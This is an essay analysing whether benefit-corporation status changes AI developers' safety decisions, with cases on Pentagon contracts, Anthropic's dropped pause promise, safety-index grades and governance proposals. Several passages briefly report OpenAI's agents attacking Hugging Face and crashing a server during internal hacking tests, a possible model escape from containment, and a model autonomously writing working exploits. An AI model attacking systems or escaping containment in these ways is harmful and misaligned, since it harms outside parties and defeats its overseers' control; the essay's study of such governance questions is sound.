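OpenAI Group had been a PBC for four months when Trump issued his order against Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused.

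OpenAI said it had the same concerns as Anthropic, and that the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the deal's limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Within days, after a public backlash, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance to the contract.

Two companies with the same legal form gave the same customer different answers in the same week. The practical difference may be smaller than the publicity suggested, because both objected to the same two uses. They disagreed about whether existing law was enough protection against those uses or whether the supplier should be able to refuse them.

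The balancing duty does not settle that disagreement. Anthropic's directors could reasonably think that surveillance law is outdated and that a supplier's refusal protects the public. OpenAI's directors could reasonably think that the Pentagon would otherwise buy from a supplier that asked for no limits. xAI, for example, has committed to deploying AI for the military "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute. A court applying the sound-judgment test would almost certainly accept either argument.

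If selling to the military counts as a safety and security decision, OpenAI arguably should have been the stricter of the two, because its charter has a mission-only clause. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract.

Comparing two companies provides only weak evidence about the effect of benefit status. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon and was defending terms it had set, while OpenAI had a chance to take business from a rival. If their positions had been reversed, their answers might have been too. Still, if benefit status strongly affected decisions like this one, the two companies should have been less likely to decide differently.

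### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks that exploited them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

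In June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to Sol, an OpenAI model.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its most capable model by holding back Mythos Preview, and it has not said what that cost. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a new model would have added a tenth to that, a 90-day delay would cost roughly $1.7 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, so it could afford several such delays.

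Anthropic also had selfish reasons to hold back Mythos Preview. If criminals had used the model to shut down hospitals or empty bank accounts, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and probably new regulation. An ordinary company with competent lawyers might well have done the same. Limiting access was also good publicity, because it signaled to every large company that Anthropic had a model powerful enough to worry about.

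Anthropic's own rules suggest that executives made the decision. According to Sharma, the Frontier Red Team tests each model before release for abilities that could help attackers, and the company then decides case by case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. A board committee helps oversee this work. There is no public evidence that the committee or the trust asked for the delay, or that management would have released the model without them.

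The evidence on this point is slightly better for OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee requested two delays. But the committee's powers do not come from OpenAI's status as a benefit corporation.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the time, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post.

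Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion that month. Anthropic now instead publishes regular Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding and, in some cases, reviews by outside experts. It moved some of its former commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

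Anthropic could still pause in theory. The newsletter Memorandum describes a "dual condition" for a pause, under which Anthropic must be leading the field and the risk of catastrophe must be material. The first requirement is the bigger obstacle, because when several developers are close together, Anthropic can usually argue that it isn't clearly ahead, however dangerous its own model may be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments no longer made sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". He argues that if a careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead and humanity ends up worse off. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that this ignores many possible effects of a pause. For example, a leading developer that stopped and explained why could persuade governments that the danger was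 real. Mythos Preview alarmed leaders in finance and government around the world, which supports this argument. But no leading developer has tried a long pause, so both sides are guessing about how rivals would respond.

The board and the trust also had their clearest formal role in this decision. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this rule, its directors approved the removal of the pause and the trustees at least had a chance to object. Nobody outside the company knows whether any trustee did.

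They may have agreed with Kaplan, so it would be unfair to conclude that they neglected the mission. The purpose clause does not help anyone decide whether he is right, since a director could cite "the long-term benefit of humanity" either to keep the pause or to drop it. But the episode suggests that benefit status is a weak restraint, because the company kept its legal form, its trust and its founders and still gave up its most expensive promise.

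The new policy does give the trust one power that looks useful. Sharma reports that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model mainly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers and its own would add little extra risk. Companies in a race can use this argument to justify almost anything, so requiring a second opinion is sensible. Sharma asks what happens if the board and the trust disagree with management, and who checks that they have approved before the company proceeds.

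Outsiders could do little if the trustees approved such reports too easily. The trust agreement lets outside shareholders enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce it, but they are the parties an outsider would most want to check.

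### What Anthropic told investors

Only weeks before Anthropic filed for its listing, Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic is more cautious about what it will do itself. Mowshowitz reads the company as willing to let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

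The essay and the prospectus are consistent, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, as countries often do with carbon taxes. But the practical message to investors was that Anthropic would keep racing until its competitors agreed to stop.

An ordinary company would have had trouble promising to slow down even if its rivals did not, because its directors would have had to show how the promise served stockholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors could have justified that promise by its benefit to the public, and they would have had a strong defense in court. They chose not to make it, at a time when new stockholders could have bought shares knowing about it.

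Anthropic's position on pausing frontier development is close to that of its rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause it, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such statement was conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies committed to moving first or specified what would trigger or end a pause.

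The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI are benefit corporations, and the other two are not. In April 2025, before it became a PBC, OpenAI made room to relax its safeguards in response to competitors. Its benefit status can't have caused that change, but it hasn't led OpenAI to reverse the change either.

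### How the developers score

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine developers through 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the developers returned. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to public messaging. A panel of seven outside experts graded each company on a fixed scale in the areas they knew. The institute averaged these grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score.

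| Developer | Legal form | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Governance | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | PBC since October 2025 | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary | C | C | 2.01 | C- | C | D |
| Meta | Ordinary | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | Ordinary; a benefit corporation until 2024 | D | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |

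The other four developers are Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. None is a benefit corporation, and none scored above a D-.

The two benefit corporations come first and second. But this result is partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators measures a company's legal structure and lists benefit status as an example of a good one. The letter grades for the five areas other than governance average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order is the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google almost disappears.

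The differences within each group are also large. Google DeepMind's overall score is 0.69 points above Meta's, though neither Google nor Meta has benefit status. That gap is about as large as Anthropic's 0.65-point lead over Google DeepMind.

Some of the evidence behind the grades is more informative than the grades themselves. The institute counted publications on technical safety research since 2023, extending a list compiled by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and xAI none. The count treats minor and major papers the same, but Google DeepMind's total shows that an ordinary company can pay for a lot of safety research.

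Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, and OpenAI did so at least three months before it became a PBC. The index's July 2025 edition had already credited OpenAI with a published policy and linked the publication to press reports about the company's restrictive agreements with departing staff. The reviewers in 2026 also thought that OpenAI's handling of complaints fell short of the policy.

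The companies also differ in who has the formal power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has that power, and Anthropic's board and trust must approve certain risk reports. The reviewers found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases and that xAI's doesn't specify who has authority to decide. This is probably the most important difference between the two groups, and it comes from the trust, the nonprofit and the attorneys general. Google could give a committee the same powers without changing the purpose in its charter.

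The index has limits that its publisher mostly admits. Companies choose what to disclose, and the institute has to assume that their official reports are true, so a developer that writes well about safety may score better than one that does more but discloses less. The institute stopped collecting evidence a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not affect OpenAI's grade. The institute explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which may have lowered its grade relative to rivals that accepted looser terms.

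xAI's results can't show what losing benefit status did. The first index appeared in November 2024, six months after xAI dropped the status, so there is no earlier grade to compare. Its fall from a D to an F happened under the same legal form.

Lévesque, in her review for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, examines more directly whether legal structure affects conduct. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and has an advantage over the index because she can follow OpenAI through its several legal forms. She concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" and blames the cost of building AI, which forces every developer to keep raising money.

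She is right about the pressure, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise is a good example. But her "any" goes too far. Refusing the Pentagon put billions of dollars at risk, and accepting its terms would have been easier. The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers, but if every costly decision counts as a clever investment, no conduct could disprove her conclusion.

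### Founders who would have been careful anyway

Suppose the two benefit corporations really are somewhat more careful. That still would not show that benefit status made them so.

The table includes only five American developers, and a random ranking of them would put the two benefit corporations in the top two places one time in ten. Researchers usually want a much smaller probability of a chance result before they accept that an effect is real. The grades are also not independent, because the same reviewers graded all the companies.

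Selection is a more serious problem. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and chose the PBC form the following year. People willing to leave a leading AI company to start one they thought would be safer were likely to run it differently whatever they wrote in its charter. In Wilburn and Wilburn's study of benefit reports, too, the companies that reported well were mostly those already inclined to.

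OpenAI's history is different but no easier to interpret. It became a PBC partly because investors wanted the profit caps removed, and it accepted extra safeguards partly because two attorneys general insisted on them. Musk adopted the form at xAI and dropped it about a year later, with no visible safety work in between. Of the three developers that have had benefit status, only Anthropic's founders appear to have chosen it out of concern for safety. Anthropic also has the best grades, as one would expect if concern for safety led to both the choice of form and the grades.

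For a large group of companies, researchers could partly correct for this by matching each one with similar ordinary companies, as Dammann did by matching each listed PBC with 20. There are not 20 companies similar to Anthropic. Google is far richer and older, Meta makes its money from advertising, and the Chinese developers work under different laws. Researchers also have no statistical control for how much the founders worried about AI in 2020.

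### Whether the form helps founders keep their course

Defenders of benefit status can reasonably reply to the selection problem that founders who care about safety do choose the form, but that it also helps them keep caring. A founder's convictions are strongest at the beginning, when the company has little money to lose. Later, investors, suppliers, staff with valuable shares and competitors who are shipping faster put pressure on those convictions. A charter that mentions humanity gives the founder something to cite in response, and it attracts employees and investors who already know what they are joining. Michael Dorff makes a similar point when he calls the statutes tools for reinforcement.

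If this is right, comparing Anthropic with Google in a single year misses the effect, which would show in how much Anthropic's conduct deteriorates over time compared with an otherwise identical company without benefit corporation status. No such company exists, but the reply still implies that Anthropic should keep its early commitments better than ordinary companies keep theirs.

The events of February 2026 give mixed support to the idea that benefit status reinforces a company's safety commitments. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when a very powerful customer wanted them removed. It might have done so without benefit status, but a nervous board at an ordinary company could easily have asked how the refusal served stockholders and wanted a better answer than the company's principles. In the same week, however, Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, the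 promise that could have cost it the most. Google and Meta, which are not benefit corporations, weakened theirs as well.

Anthropic's founders would probably say that they kept to their mission, which was always to stay at the frontier and make it safer, and that a promise that removed them from the frontier had become an obstacle. They may fully believe this. But if keeping a safety promise and dropping it both count as loyalty to the mission, an outsider can't tell whether the benefit corporation form is helping them stay loyal.

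Two kinds of evidence would help more than another year of grades. The first is documents from a lawsuit or a former director showing that a board member had changed a decision by citing the public benefit. Even one such case would be better proof than anything now public. The second is how Anthropic behaves after a change of leadership. Anthropic has had both its founders and its legal form from the start, so nobody can separate their effects. If most of the founders left and the company still refused profitable but dangerous work, the form and the trust would deserve some of the credit.

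## Which safety decisions benefit status can and cannot affect

Nobody can yet separate the effect of benefit status from the convictions of the founders who chose it. It is easier to work out where the status could have an effect at all, because the statute works only through a company's directors. Four questions narrow it down:

- Does the decision reach the board? The balancing duty does nothing about a choice that an engineer makes on a Tuesday afternoon and never mentions to a director.
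- Would ordinary corporate law have stood in the way of the safer choice? If not, the status adds little except encouragement.
- Can someone with the power to act see the decision, and would that person gain from acting, or at least have a duty to act?
- Can the people in control remove the duty first?

The table applies them to seven decisions from the cases. For MPower and Allbirds, "the safer choice" means the one that would have better served the company's stated purpose.

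| Decision | Did it reach the board? | Did ordinary law block the safer choice? | Who could see it and had a reason to act? | Could those in control remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPower accepts its lenders' rescue | Yes, through a committee | Perhaps, by favoring the highest price | Other stockholders, who wanted more money | Yes, once the lenders held nearly 85% |
| Allbirds gives up conservation for computing | Yes | No | Shareholders saw it, but most who voted wanted it | Yes, and they did |
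| xAI runs gas turbines in Memphis | Unknown | No | Neighbors, who could not sue over the duty | Yes, and they did so a month earlier |
| OpenAI delays two releases | Yes, through the Foundation's committee | No | The committee itself | Only with the Foundation's approval |
| OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | Apparently not | No | Nobody outside the company | Only with the Foundation's approval |
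| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | No public record of a vote | No | The chief executive made the safer choice himself | Today, only with a director the founders don't choose |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Yes, if it followed its own policy | Perhaps, if a pause had lasted | The trustees, whom the board had to consult | Today, only with a director the founders don't choose |

Ordinary corporate law mostly allowed the safer choice. A company without benefit status could have waited for pollution controls in Memphis, or kept its hacking tests switched off after the agents crashed a server. Benefit status gives directors extra freedom, but a lack of freedom was seldom why they made the less safe choice.

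Whether anyone can remove the duty depends more on the company than on the decision. The duty looks safest at OpenAI, where the Foundation must approve any change to the mission, but it could weaken even there. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is unlikely to agree while he is suing the company.

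A state official with the right to sue might have made xAI's duty harder to ignore. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, and that Delaware's cannot. The claim about Nevada is doubtful, because the state's statute appears to reserve these suits for the company, its directors and its larger owners. An official would also have had to act before xAI lost its public purpose in May 2024, and hardly anyone knew before then that it had one or was about to lose it.

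For most safety decisions, removal is unnecessary anyway, because a board can cite the public benefit as its reason for releasing a risky model.

### Nine decisions

| Decision | Does it reach the board? | Would ordinary law block the safer choice? | Who could see it and act? | Can benefit status affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a takeover or merger | Yes | Yes, once the board has decided to sell | Stockholders, who usually want the higher price | Plausibly |
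| Giving up a customer | If the customer is very large | Rarely | The customer, and staff who hear about it | Plausibly, but only slightly |
| Funding safety research | As part of the budget | Only if the research could never pay off | Hardly anyone outside | Plausibly, but only slightly |
| Delaying a release | Sometimes | No | A committee or trust with a right to know | Only with an added enforcer |
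| Publishing test results | Seldom | No | Officials, if a law or agreement requires publication | Only with an added enforcer |
| Weakening a safety framework | If the company's own rules send it there | No | Anyone who compares the two versions, but few with power | Only with an added enforcer |
| Containing models during internal tests | Hardly ever | No | Staff, and outsiders once something has gone wrong | Only with an added enforcer whom staff must tell |
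| Slowing down while rivals do not | Yes | Perhaps, if the cost were lasting | Everyone, but hardly anyone with power would gain | Almost certainly not |
| Compensating outsiders who are harmed | If the sums are large | No | The victims, who have no rights under the statute | Almost certainly not |

An added enforcer means a trust, a nonprofit parent or an attorney general with a specific power over the company.

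### Takeovers, customers and research budgets

A merger needs the board's approval, and it is the only decision discussed here where the law for ordinary corporations can require directors to make the less safe choice. If an AI developer's board had decided to sell and the highest bidder planned to close the safety team, an ordinary corporation's board would normally have to accept that bid. After the *Drakes Landing* ruling, a PBC's board could accept a lower one, and stockholders who sued over the lost money would probably fail.

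The same board could also sell to the highest bidder, so benefit status only gives it the option to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI may never need that option, because their size and special shares already deter buyers. It matters more for a small developer that a richer rival could afford to buy.

Benefit status matters less when a company gives up a customer, because an ordinary board could have defended even Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms on business grounds. The status would matter more if the customer paid well, kept the work secret and harmed only strangers. An ordinary director who wanted to refuse that contract would have to find a business reason, while a PBC's director could record the harm as the reason.

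Even so, OpenAI, also a PBC, accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. Two PBCs can differ like this because, as Gadinis writes, corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

Boards approve research budgets, but ordinary companies already spend a lot on safety. Google DeepMind published nearly as many safety papers as Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's count. Benefit status could help with research that is also useful to rivals, such as a monitoring method that any developer can copy. Investors might object that this work helps competitors, and a PBC's board could accept that it does and fund it anyway.

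Anthropic's finances limit this freedom. The company lost $1.26 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque, so safety research competes for money with very large computing bills. Outsiders also can't see the budget.

A nonprofit owner may do more for safety than benefit status does. The OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to two causes, health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the foundation had not said when it would spend the money. How the foundation divides the money also matters, since curing diseases is worthwhile but does not make a model safer.

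### Decisions that need an added enforcer

Any company is allowed to delay a model, but usually no one who wants a delay has the power to insist on one. The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns features of GPT-4o that allegedly fostered psychological dependency in users. According to Gadinis's summary, the plaintiffs allege that the safety team asked for more time for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and that OpenAI overrode the request to launch before a competitor.

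OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, when a nonprofit board still controlled the company and had to put the mission ahead of profit. If the allegation is true, a duty stronger than any PBC's made no difference, perhaps because nobody brought the request to the board. A similar request could now go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews models before release and has since asked for two delays and got them.

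Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less well suited to this job. It must approve certain risk reports, but otherwise its main power is to replace directors, and Anthropic could easily decide on a release before new directors had read the test results.

Benefit status also does little to make a company publish test results, because the board chooses what to measure in its statement to stockholders. Gadinis finds that the annual reports of listed technology companies are full of grand statements about AI but contain almost no data. Meta's entire risk disclosure about AI in 2025 was one sentence.

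The useful information is in voluntary reports, and among large American companies, Microsoft, which has no benefit status, publishes the most detailed ones. The chief executive must personally certify the annual report but does not sign these voluntary reports. An outside enforcer could require more. California's SB 53 penalizes companies for missing or misleading safety documents, and OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires a public report, though none had been found by early December.

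A weakened safety framework is much easier to spot, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, within a week of a new version of Anthropic's framework. SaferAI objected that the new version replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones. It cut the score again a year later, to 1.7. Neither cut appears to have hurt Anthropic financially, since investors later valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars more.

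The trustees had a better chance to object in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic's policy required the board only to consult them, so they could not have blocked the change. A veto over changes that remove a safeguard would let the trust enforce the framework, as long as the trustees were willing to disagree with the founders.

Of the decisions in this group, containing models during internal tests has the weakest case for inclusion. OpenAI already had an enforcer, but employees continued and restarted the tests, apparently without consulting it. An enforcer could affect these decisions only if staff had to report to it immediately and it had people who could read the logs.

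### Slowing down alone, and paying for harm

A long pause is one of the few choices that a PBC's directors could defend much more easily than an ordinary board could. But the status can only protect directors who want to slow down, and almost everyone around them would lose from a pause, because staff own shares, suppliers expect payment, and investors have paid for growth.

Even a sincere enforcer might not make a company stop alone, because it could share Anthropic's view that doing so lets less careful companies take the lead. Fried and Reiter (2026) make a related argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, that guardians at one or two firms do society little good because rivals without guardians rush to take the business those firms give up. This argument is stronger for a product that others can copy than for a leading developer whose model is months ahead, since a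 pause by that developer would at least gain the months rivals need to catch up.

In the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and help a rival that is about to reach AGI first, provided the rival is "value-aligned" and careful about safety. A lawyer in the office of Delaware's attorney general called the PBC's adoption of the Charter one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the PBC legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. OpenAI's directors would also have to agree that a rival was safety-conscious and close to AGI, and they have obvious reasons not to.

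Benefit status gives a company's victims no additional claim to compensation. They rely on the same injury law as victims of any other company.

The largest group of such claims against OpenAI concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account for planning gun violence. According to Gadinis, a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders closed the account instead of doing so because the case did not meet their threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat. The user killed eight people the following February. CIVICUS Lens (2026), the magazine of a civil society alliance, reported in late November that OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over its failure to warn the police, including one from the province's government. None of these claims depends on OpenAI being a PBC.

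A PBC board could pay victims before a court ordered it to, but an ordinary board could do the same by settling. The sums in single cases are usually small for companies of this size. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. After a catastrophe, no developer could pay for the damage, whatever its directors wanted.

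### Whether the form frees directors

Defenders of the benefit corporation usually say that it lets directors put safety first. Their strongest argument is that most directors would rather do the right thing, but corporate law makes them justify every decent impulse by its expected profit, and some can't be justified that way. They say a public purpose in the charter removes that requirement and tells investors in advance what they are buying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appealed to this idea on the day of the listing when he said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start, as McQue reported.

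The nine decisions support a narrow version of the claim. Ordinary corporate law plainly blocks the safer choice in a sale of the company and might block a long pause, but it seldom affects the other decisions. Directors already had most of the freedom the status offers. They also haven't used the added freedom where it is greatest, since Anthropic told investors it would slow down only if its rivals did too.

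Freedom from stockholders may also be the wrong protection for a company's mission. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that AI companies have weakened shareholders, when other groups around a private company may threaten its mission more. Fried and Reiter cite its description of employees with shares as "superstakeholders", who may care more about profit than about the mission. The revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI fits this argument, because it came from employees and the board did not answer to shareholders.

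Benefit status may still tip a few close decisions over many years, but this effect would be hard to detect and is easy to exaggerate.

### Whether it is empty without an enforcer

More evidence supports the opposite view, including the missing reports that nobody sued over and xAI's quiet exit from benefit status. Benefit status affects four of the nine decisions only when someone else has a specific power to intervene. Variant advises founders to create such powers early, while control is easy to give up, because later investors make them harder to add.

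The word "empty" is still too strong, because takeover law did change and a court has now applied the change. Fried and Reiter also raise a serious objection to enforcers. They describe trustees and nonprofit directors who can override investors as "agents without principals", who answer to nobody and have no financial reason to do the job well. The usual worry is that these enforcers will give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much and damage their own cause.

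Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. After the company announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied West Bank, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell it there, which the independent directors had tried to prevent. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement, although a company of that size loses value for many reasons. Fried and Reiter read the firing of Sam Altman in the same way. The directors who had worried about safety left, followed by several safety-minded researchers.

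Two failures are a small sample, and at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement had worked quietly for two decades. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But the pattern is useful to compare with OpenAI's SSC. The directors who fired Altman used their strongest power, and doing so destroyed their position. The SSC asked for two delays to particular products, and the company agreed without a public fight. A guardian with modest power over a specific decision may therefore do better than one who can only change who runs the company.

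On that view, Anthropic's trust looks awkward because its main power, replacing directors, is a large one. If the trustees objected to one release, they would probably have to threaten to use that power. They might reasonably decide that a single model wasn't worth a crisis, and so do too little.

Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026 before the prospectus came out, preferred Anthropic's design because a large majority of investors could dismiss the trustees, which should discourage extreme decisions. The founders can now overrule the trust with the employees' support, so investors are no longer the main check on it. If the Harvard Law Review's argument about employees is right, the new design protects commercial growth at least as well as the old one did.

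### Whether it shields managers

The most hostile reading is that benefit status protects managers from accountability to both investors and the public. Managers can tell investors that the mission explains disappointing profits, and tell the public that their duty to balance interests requires attention to investors. Marquis calls AI companies' use of the form "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing" that gives an appearance of accountability and helps them avoid stricter oversight.

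The MPower ruling is good evidence for the legal half of this, because it protected both the directors and the investors who had pushed for the deal. In a takeover, then, the rule protects careless or self-interested boards as well as careful ones, at least if they keep good minutes and have no obvious conflict of interest.

Elsewhere, benefit status adds little legal protection. The business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors, which is why so few of the nine decisions would lead to a successful lawsuit at any company. Managers who are secure in their positions are mostly secure because of their votes. Elon Musk is better protected at SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, than any executive is by a balancing duty, and Anthropic's founders rely on their special share.

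Nor does the status keep outsiders from suing, as California, Public Citizen and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs all did.

The political half of Marquis's argument is harder to judge, because nobody can know how many laws legislators would have passed if the developers had looked less virtuous. California's SB 53 applies to large developers regardless of legal form, which is some evidence against him. His example is also poor, since he described xAI as a PBC more than a year after it gave up benefit status in Nevada. But the mistake may help his broader point a little, because if an informed critic couldn't tell whether a company still had the status, ordinary users couldn't either, and the company could have kept whatever reputation came with it.

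### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs or private companies. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could keep a public list of willing candidates.

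In-house and outside experts would keep the committee informed about risks. The committee would propose compliance rules to the full board, require regular safety audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they would rather spend building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

The proposal would help most with containment. OpenAI's staff could decide on their own to let an alarming test continue, and regular audits would at least give directors a chance to discover that this was normal practice. Audits would come too late for an escape that lasts one weekend, so the compliance rules would also need to specify what staff must report and how quickly.

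Benefit status could also affect release delays and changes to the safety framework, because both would go to directors who understood them. Anthropic's trust, for example, currently has no such specialist.

However, Fan and Nguyen's committee can only make recommendations, so the full board could reject its advice on a release and proceed. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, which already makes it stronger on paper than the committee the law would require.

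They also justify the committee by the benefit "of the shareholders" and have it study AI's risks and benefits to the corporation, so a danger that fell only on outsiders might not count. Benefit status could improve the proposal, because a PBC's committee could tell the board to protect outsiders even where the danger didn't threaten the company. The committee would bring the decision to the directors, and benefit status would allow them to act for the outsiders' sake.

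An expert committee could also make it easier to sue a board for failing in its duty of oversight, because directors could hardly claim they hadn't been warned if the committee had put its objections in writing. This might make boards listen, but it could also tempt committees to write less down.

The legal route is the weakest part of the plan. The state where a company is incorporated governs its board, so the plan depends on Delaware for Anthropic and OpenAI and on Texas for SpaceX, and a company that disliked the rule could reincorporate in another state. Recent changes to Delaware law have mostly loosened the constraints on boards. Fan and Nguyen compare their committee with the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, but the federal regulation they cite mainly requires a company to disclose whether it has them. Stock exchanges impose firmer requirements, though Nasdaq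 exempts controlled companies such as Anthropic from some of them.

The proposal also covers only startups, so it would leave out Google and Meta. That would make little sense, because those older companies are building the same kind of model.

### Enforcing the mission through the stock market

In *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) announced that her report for the AI Now Institute would end with ways campaigners can hold AI companies to their word. She expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission before profit, but also to create new ways to do so, through shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

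Securities law would help most with publishing test results. It does not require companies to disclose every result, but stockholders can win damages over misleading statements, which gives them a reason to sue that the balancing duty does not give them. Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, paid $30 million in 2024 to settle claims that it had overstated how widely customers used its AI, the largest such settlement Gadinis found.

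Claims by misled investors could also reach some decisions about containment and safety frameworks. If a developer told investors that it ran every dangerous test in a sealed environment, and its staff knew this was untrue, a later escape could lead to a large claim. A company that praised its safety framework while ignoring it could face the same kind of claim. A company that openly weakened its framework would usually avoid such a claim because it would have misled no one.

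Courts have so far treated vague boasts more leniently than precise statements. Gadinis describes a case about General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, in which the judge let a claim proceed over the statement that there was no human "in the loop", since remote operators had stepped in every four or five miles. The judge dismissed claims about the phrase "fully autonomous". In a case against Tesla, courts treated "absurdly safe" as mere sales talk. Developers can learn from these rulings that saying "we take safety extremely seriously" carries less legal risk than saying "we stop training if a model passes this test". Securities law could therefore make published safety promises more honest but also less common.

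Gadinis concludes that disclosure law governs whether companies' statements about AI are accurate, but not their conduct. California's deception claim against OpenAI has the same limit, although it protects the public rather than investors.

Shareholder activism could influence some decisions that lawsuits can't. Shareholders can propose that a company publish its test results, explain a change to its framework or stop selling to a particular customer. Proposals to publish test results are the most likely to succeed, because even investors who care only about money want to know whether the product might cause a disaster. A proposal to give up a customer is less likely to succeed, since most shareholders would be voting against their own income.

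Shareholder votes have little power at these companies because Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else, as can Musk at SpaceX. Meta's settlement over children's safety followed years of shareholder complaints and litigation, which suggests that a losing shareholder campaign can still add to other pressure, though slowly.

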